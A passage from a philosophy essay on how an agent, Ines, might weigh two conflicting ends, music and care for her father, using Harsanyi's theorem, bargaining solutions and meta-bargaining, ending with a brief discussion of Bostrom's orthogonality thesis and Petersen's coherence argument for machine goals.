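So Ines has to choose now, but she needs a full ranking only if she wants to plan far ahead or delegate. Without the ranking, the argument still shows that what she does is partly arbitrary, but it doesn't show the same of her goal.

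### Which conditions reason requires

If Ines accepts Harsanyi's premises, rationality requires her ranking to take the form of a weighted sum but leaves the weights open. The bargaining solutions settle more by adding further conditions. If reason required all of those conditions, structural rationality would settle more than the argument allows.

The axioms can't all be requirements of rationality, because no rule can satisfy both contraction consistency and monotonicity along with the conditions that the Nash and equal-fractions solutions share. Peitler suggests reading Nash's axioms as qualities we would want in an arbitrator. This helps test the axioms, because an arbitrator has duties to the parties that Ines doesn't have to her ends.

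**Symmetry** looks like one of those duties. Peitler argues that fairness requires equal consideration, which needn't produce equal outcomes. He cites the American Arbitration Association, whose arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5 per cent of cases. He also suspects that people like coin tosses partly because the loser feels better about having had a chance. To exclude that effect, he imagines that the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret. The effect is also absent when Ines tosses a coin to choose between her ends, because an end such as music has no feelings.

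Nash's symmetry condition can be harmful when lotteries aren't available. If Ines could have only (10, 9), (9, 10) or (0, 0), it would require her to choose (0, 0), the only point that treats both ends equally, even though it is worse for both. Peitler therefore weakens the condition to require only that she treat the two good options alike, which for one person means being indifferent between them. That is still a claim about how much Ines cares about each end, and she can reject it without being incoherent.

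**Freedom of units** is a reasonable requirement if the utilities contain no information about how the ends compare. Doubling a column then shouldn't change her choice, because it changes nothing real. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Rachmilevitch (2012) finds two views at the core of bargaining theory. The Nash and equal-fractions solutions assume that the size of the numbers means nothing, while the weighted-sum and equal-gains rules assume that the numbers have a concrete meaning, such as willingness to pay.

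If Ines does have an exchange rate between her ends, a rule that ignores units discards it. Requiring the rule to ignore units is convenient for someone without an exchange rate, but it can't show that she has none.

Contraction consistency is the condition most plausibly required by rationality. Anyone who always picks the top option in one fixed ranking satisfies it. But Ines is still looking for such a ranking, and Peitler's definition of rationality requires only that her choice from each list fit some ranking that follows expected utility. That ranking can differ from list to list.

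Peitler also shows that contraction consistency, imposed in full, conflicts with the rest of his axioms. Under relative utilitarianism, which he derives from them, the residency scores 0.94 and full-time care scores 1 when the tour is available and worth 14 for music. If the promoter cancels the tour, the highest available value for music falls to 9 and the residency scores 1.3 against 1 for care, so removing a third option reverses their order. When Peitler drops freedom of units and imposes contraction consistency in full, he gets the plain sum in fixed units, which Ines can't use without an exchange rate.

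Other theorists derive Nash's solution without contraction consistency. Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, calls the axiom controversial and replaces it with the Suppes–Sen principle from the theory of distributive justice. Under this principle, one outcome is better than another if it gives everyone more, or would if the parties swapped places in it.

If Ines can choose units freely, she can double the numbers for care, making the residency worth (9, 6) and Nash's lottery worth (6.43, 10). Swapping the lottery's two numbers gives (10, 6.43), which beats the residency on both, so the principle rules the residency out. Between two people, the swap expresses the impartial idea that it doesn't matter who gets which share. But Ines may think it matters very much whether music or her father's care gets the larger share.

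*Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* weakens Nash's independence axiom and derives a class of solutions with Nash's at one extreme. Each works like an arbitrator who consults several experts, each averse to inequality, and judges each outcome by the most favourable opinion. Rationality would rule out the other solutions in the class only if it required the full axiom.

Monotonicity is easier to classify. It is a demand of fairness because its appeal comes from a complaint that a person could make, whereas Ines's two ends are not people and cannot complain.

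The premise that structural rationality leaves the settings open therefore still stands. The conditions that would determine more of Ines's choice either assume something about how she values her ends or protect parties who could complain.

### Whether the weights are already there

The premise that nothing in Ines's ends selects the settings is less secure. How much she cares about each end may be a fact she can discover by reflection. Similar answers to different questions would be a sign of this. If her judgement about rehearsals and evenings implied an *r* of 1.2, and her answer to an imaginary gamble implied 1.22, it would be odd to insist she had no exchange rate. If the answers were 0.4 one week and 3 the next, she would more likely be making them up.

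Constructing an answer needn't be arbitrary either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and are willing to measure those values against each other only in some contexts. On this account, Ines could have good grounds for an exchange rate between rehearsals and evenings at home, but still have to construct one between her career and her father's last years.

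Ines might also have a higher-order end, meaning an end about which ends to have and how strongly to hold them. For example, she might want to be someone who puts her family first. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) describes an agent whose final goal is to become motivated by certain values, such as compassion.

That wish supports a higher *r* but doesn't determine its value. She may also want to be a serious musician, so the conflict can recur between her ideals of who to be. Even if she gives the two ideals equal influence, the result can depend on the scale she uses to average them. Suppose *r* would be 0.5 under her ideal of the musician and 3 under her ideal of the daughter. If she averages the ratios, she gets 1.75 and cares for her father full-time. If she averages care's share of the total weight, which is 1/3 under the first ideal and 3/4 under the second, she gets an *r*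 of about 1.18 and takes the residency.

According to Petersen's *Machines learning values* (2020), judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard. If Ines uses a third end as the standard, she has to say why it has authority over the other two. This regress does no harm if the higher-order ends agree, or if every reasonable way of combining them leads to the same job. Otherwise she still has to decide how to combine conflicting ends, now at the higher level.

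An agent may also have reasons that don't come from her ends. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought the man irrational because of what he cares about. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning and finding means to his ends.

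*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) discusses Sharon Street's version, in which the fault is structural. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic, knowing that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel. To carry out her plan, she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Ines would have the same problem if *r* were 2 on most days and 0.2 on Tuesdays. But a steady 2 and a steady 0.2 are equally coherent, and only a reason about the value of care itself could count against 0.2.

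Such reasons are plausible at the extremes. If Ines would leave her father in danger for one extra rehearsal, we could criticise her even if her preferences were consistent. It is much less plausible that such reasons distinguish an *r* of 1.2 from an *r* of 1.3, although the first leads to the residency and the second to full-time care.

If an agent changes the relative weights of her two ends during a plan, she can achieve less of both than she could have with a fixed ratio. Both ends therefore give her a reason to keep one ratio throughout the plan, though they support different ratios.

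### Bargaining over the rule

If several rules are defensible, perhaps the ends could bargain over which one to use. Economists have studied this for two people as "meta-bargaining". In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme 1986), each party names a rule. If the rules make incompatible awards, the procedure removes every outcome that gives a party more than its own rule awarded it. The parties then apply their rules to the remaining outcomes, and the process repeats if the awards are still incompatible.

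Suppose music's negotiator proposes Nash's rule, which would give music 6.43, and care's negotiator proposes equal fractions, which would give care 5.63. Ines can't have both, so she removes the outcomes that give music more than 6.43 or care more than 5.63. Nash's rule still gives music 6.43, because the point it chooses is still available. Under equal fractions, care's share drops to 5.29, because the best available results for both ends have changed. In later rounds it falls to 5.14 and then 5.07, approaching the 5.00 that Nash's rule would have given care at the start.

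Care therefore gains nothing by naming equal fractions. If both sides had named equal fractions, music could have gained by switching to Nash's rule. According to *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, Nash's rule is the only one that is an equilibrium in every two-party problem, meaning that neither party can gain by naming another rule if its opponent names Nash's. The parties may name only rules that satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry, freedom of units and risk sensitivity, which means roughly that a party doesn't lose when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

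This argument for Nash's rule is ingenious, but the procedure seems to favour that rule from the start. The procedure removes options, and Nash's rule satisfies contraction consistency, which makes it insensitive to that kind of removal. Permitted rules must also be symmetric, so nobody can propose giving care more power than music.

Changing van Damme's procedure can change which solution comes out best. In 1988, Youngsub Chun modified it so that only the equal-fractions solution did. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) adds some desirable properties to Chun's version, and the equal-fractions solution is still the only one that comes out best. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) presents another modification, under which equal gains is the only solution that is an equilibrium in every case.

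Some of the procedures also have faults. *A note on van Damme's mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1999) points out that the mechanism can fail Pareto optimality and proposes a repair that still supports Nash's rule. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) removes van Damme's restriction on which rules the parties may name and allows any number of parties. The result is still Nash's rule, so it doesn't depend on that restriction, though it does still depend on the procedure.

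A procedure can also produce a result that neither proposed rule would have chosen. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, settle disputes between rules by repeatedly improving the disagreement point until it approaches the frontier. Ines could guarantee each end the smaller of the amounts that the two rules would give it, which makes (5.63, 5.00) the new disagreement point. The remaining frontier is a straight line, so both rules select its midpoint, (6.03, 5.31).

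Ines would need another procedure to choose among these, and the same question would arise about that one. Two firms can stop the regress by agreeing on an arbitrator, because their consent binds them. Music and care aren't parties that can consent, so the regress stops only when Ines decides that one of the procedures is good enough.

### Whether choosing is the agent's responsibility

In an online debate about expected utility theory, one participant argued that people should take responsibility for choosing a single direction in which to steer the world. On this view, Ines may combine her ends with weights, but it would be a mistake to start with two conflicting goals and look for laws of rationality that determine how to trade them off, because she would be leaving to a formula a decision she should make herself.

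The other participant replied that he had a responsibility to keep his promises to other people, and not much beyond that. He wanted to work out what his preferences were, or what they should be, and was willing to try any promising method. One was to treat himself as a group of subagents and borrow from bargaining theory, and moral philosophy might be another. He asked what "taking responsibility" would involve as a method.

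Telling Ines that the choice is hers doesn't help her make it, and she may be using a formula because she takes the decision seriously. But the responsibility view is right that a formula doesn't relieve her of responsibility for the choice. If she uses equal ranges, she has decided, perhaps without noticing, that all the music on offer matters as much as all the care.

The theory is more useful for working out what each decision commits Ines to. She may not know whether *r* should be 1 or 1.5, but she can learn that taking the residency fits only ratios between 1/3 and 9/7. She can then ask whether she accepts what those ratios imply about other choices, such as how many rehearsals she would miss for an evening at home. If she doesn't, she has a reason to reconsider either the job or the smaller trade-off, though she still has to make the decision herself.

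### What would make the goal arbitrary

Calling Ines's goal "partly arbitrary" could mean that rationality permits several settings, that she has no reason to choose one over another, or that the resulting goal has no authority for her. Each of these claims needs a separate argument.

The theorems and examples support the claim that rationality permits more than one ratio. Every positive ratio satisfies Harsanyi's premises, and the conditions that would narrow the range aren't clearly requirements on a single agent. But Ines can still have a reason for the ratio she adopts. Her judgement about rehearsals supports 1.2, though someone with a different judgement could rationally use 0.8. Even if her reasons support every ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 equally, she takes the residency, so this decision doesn't require her to choose among them.

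Suppose an agent's reasons don't settle how to weigh her ends, and she simply picks a ratio. Her goal could still have authority for her. She may have taken up the violin because her school had one to spare, and if it had been a trumpet she might now love the trumpet. Few people would conclude that music has no real claim on her. People's ends usually have accidental origins, and the weights between them could too.

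Dependence on something the agent considers irrelevant does threaten a goal's authority. If Ines learns that *r* rose from 1 to 4 because she added the factory job abroad to her list, she has good reason to reject the new ratio. The same goes for a weight that doubled because she described one end twice.

A ratio she merely picked is somewhere in between. If she adopts it and still accepts it after seeing where it leads, it is as much hers as many of her other commitments. But it is easy to drop. If she picked a ratio of 1 and finds on the morning of the audition that she would rather be at home, having picked it is a weak reason to go. A better reason to keep the ratio is that shifting the weights harms both ends, though this applies mostly over a long series of choices.

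### What the Pareto condition rules out

However Ines chooses the settings, the Pareto condition limits the result. If two jobs are equally good for music and for care, she must be indifferent between them, even if one pays more or would make her famous. If she prefers the better-paid one, either she left an end off the list or she misjudged what the money would do for her father. Her overall ranking can therefore depend only on how well each option serves the ends she started with, so combining them adds no new end.

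The condition also keeps her best option on the frontier. No choice of weights can make the factory abroad or the part-time teaching job at (4, 4) her best option. This limits the arbitrariness, but only loosely, since it rules out none of the three original jobs.

It also lasts only as long as she accepts the condition, and she may reject it if music and care are each worth more to her when she has both. Having both then acts much like a third end that isn't in either column.

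Petersen hopes for much more from coherence. He is responding to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, could go with almost any final goal. Petersen argues that nobody could fully program a complex goal into a superintelligent machine, so the machine would have to learn it, using overall coherence as its standard. To be coherent, it would have to fit its goals with those of its future selves and successors, and also with those of its designers. Since he sees no sharp line between their goals and everyone else's, he concludes that the machine would seek coherence among all creatures' goals, which he thinks is plausibly just ethical reasoning. He gives this about a 30 per cent chance of happening automatically, and accepts that the argument fails for a machine with a goal simple enough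 to specify in advance. Harsanyi's theorem can make part of the idea precise. If the machine's ranking follows expected utility and respects every goal on its list, it must rank options by a weighted sum of the goals' utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine which goals belong on the list or how much weight each gets, so a sum that gives paperclips a million times the weight of human welfare is as coherent as any other.
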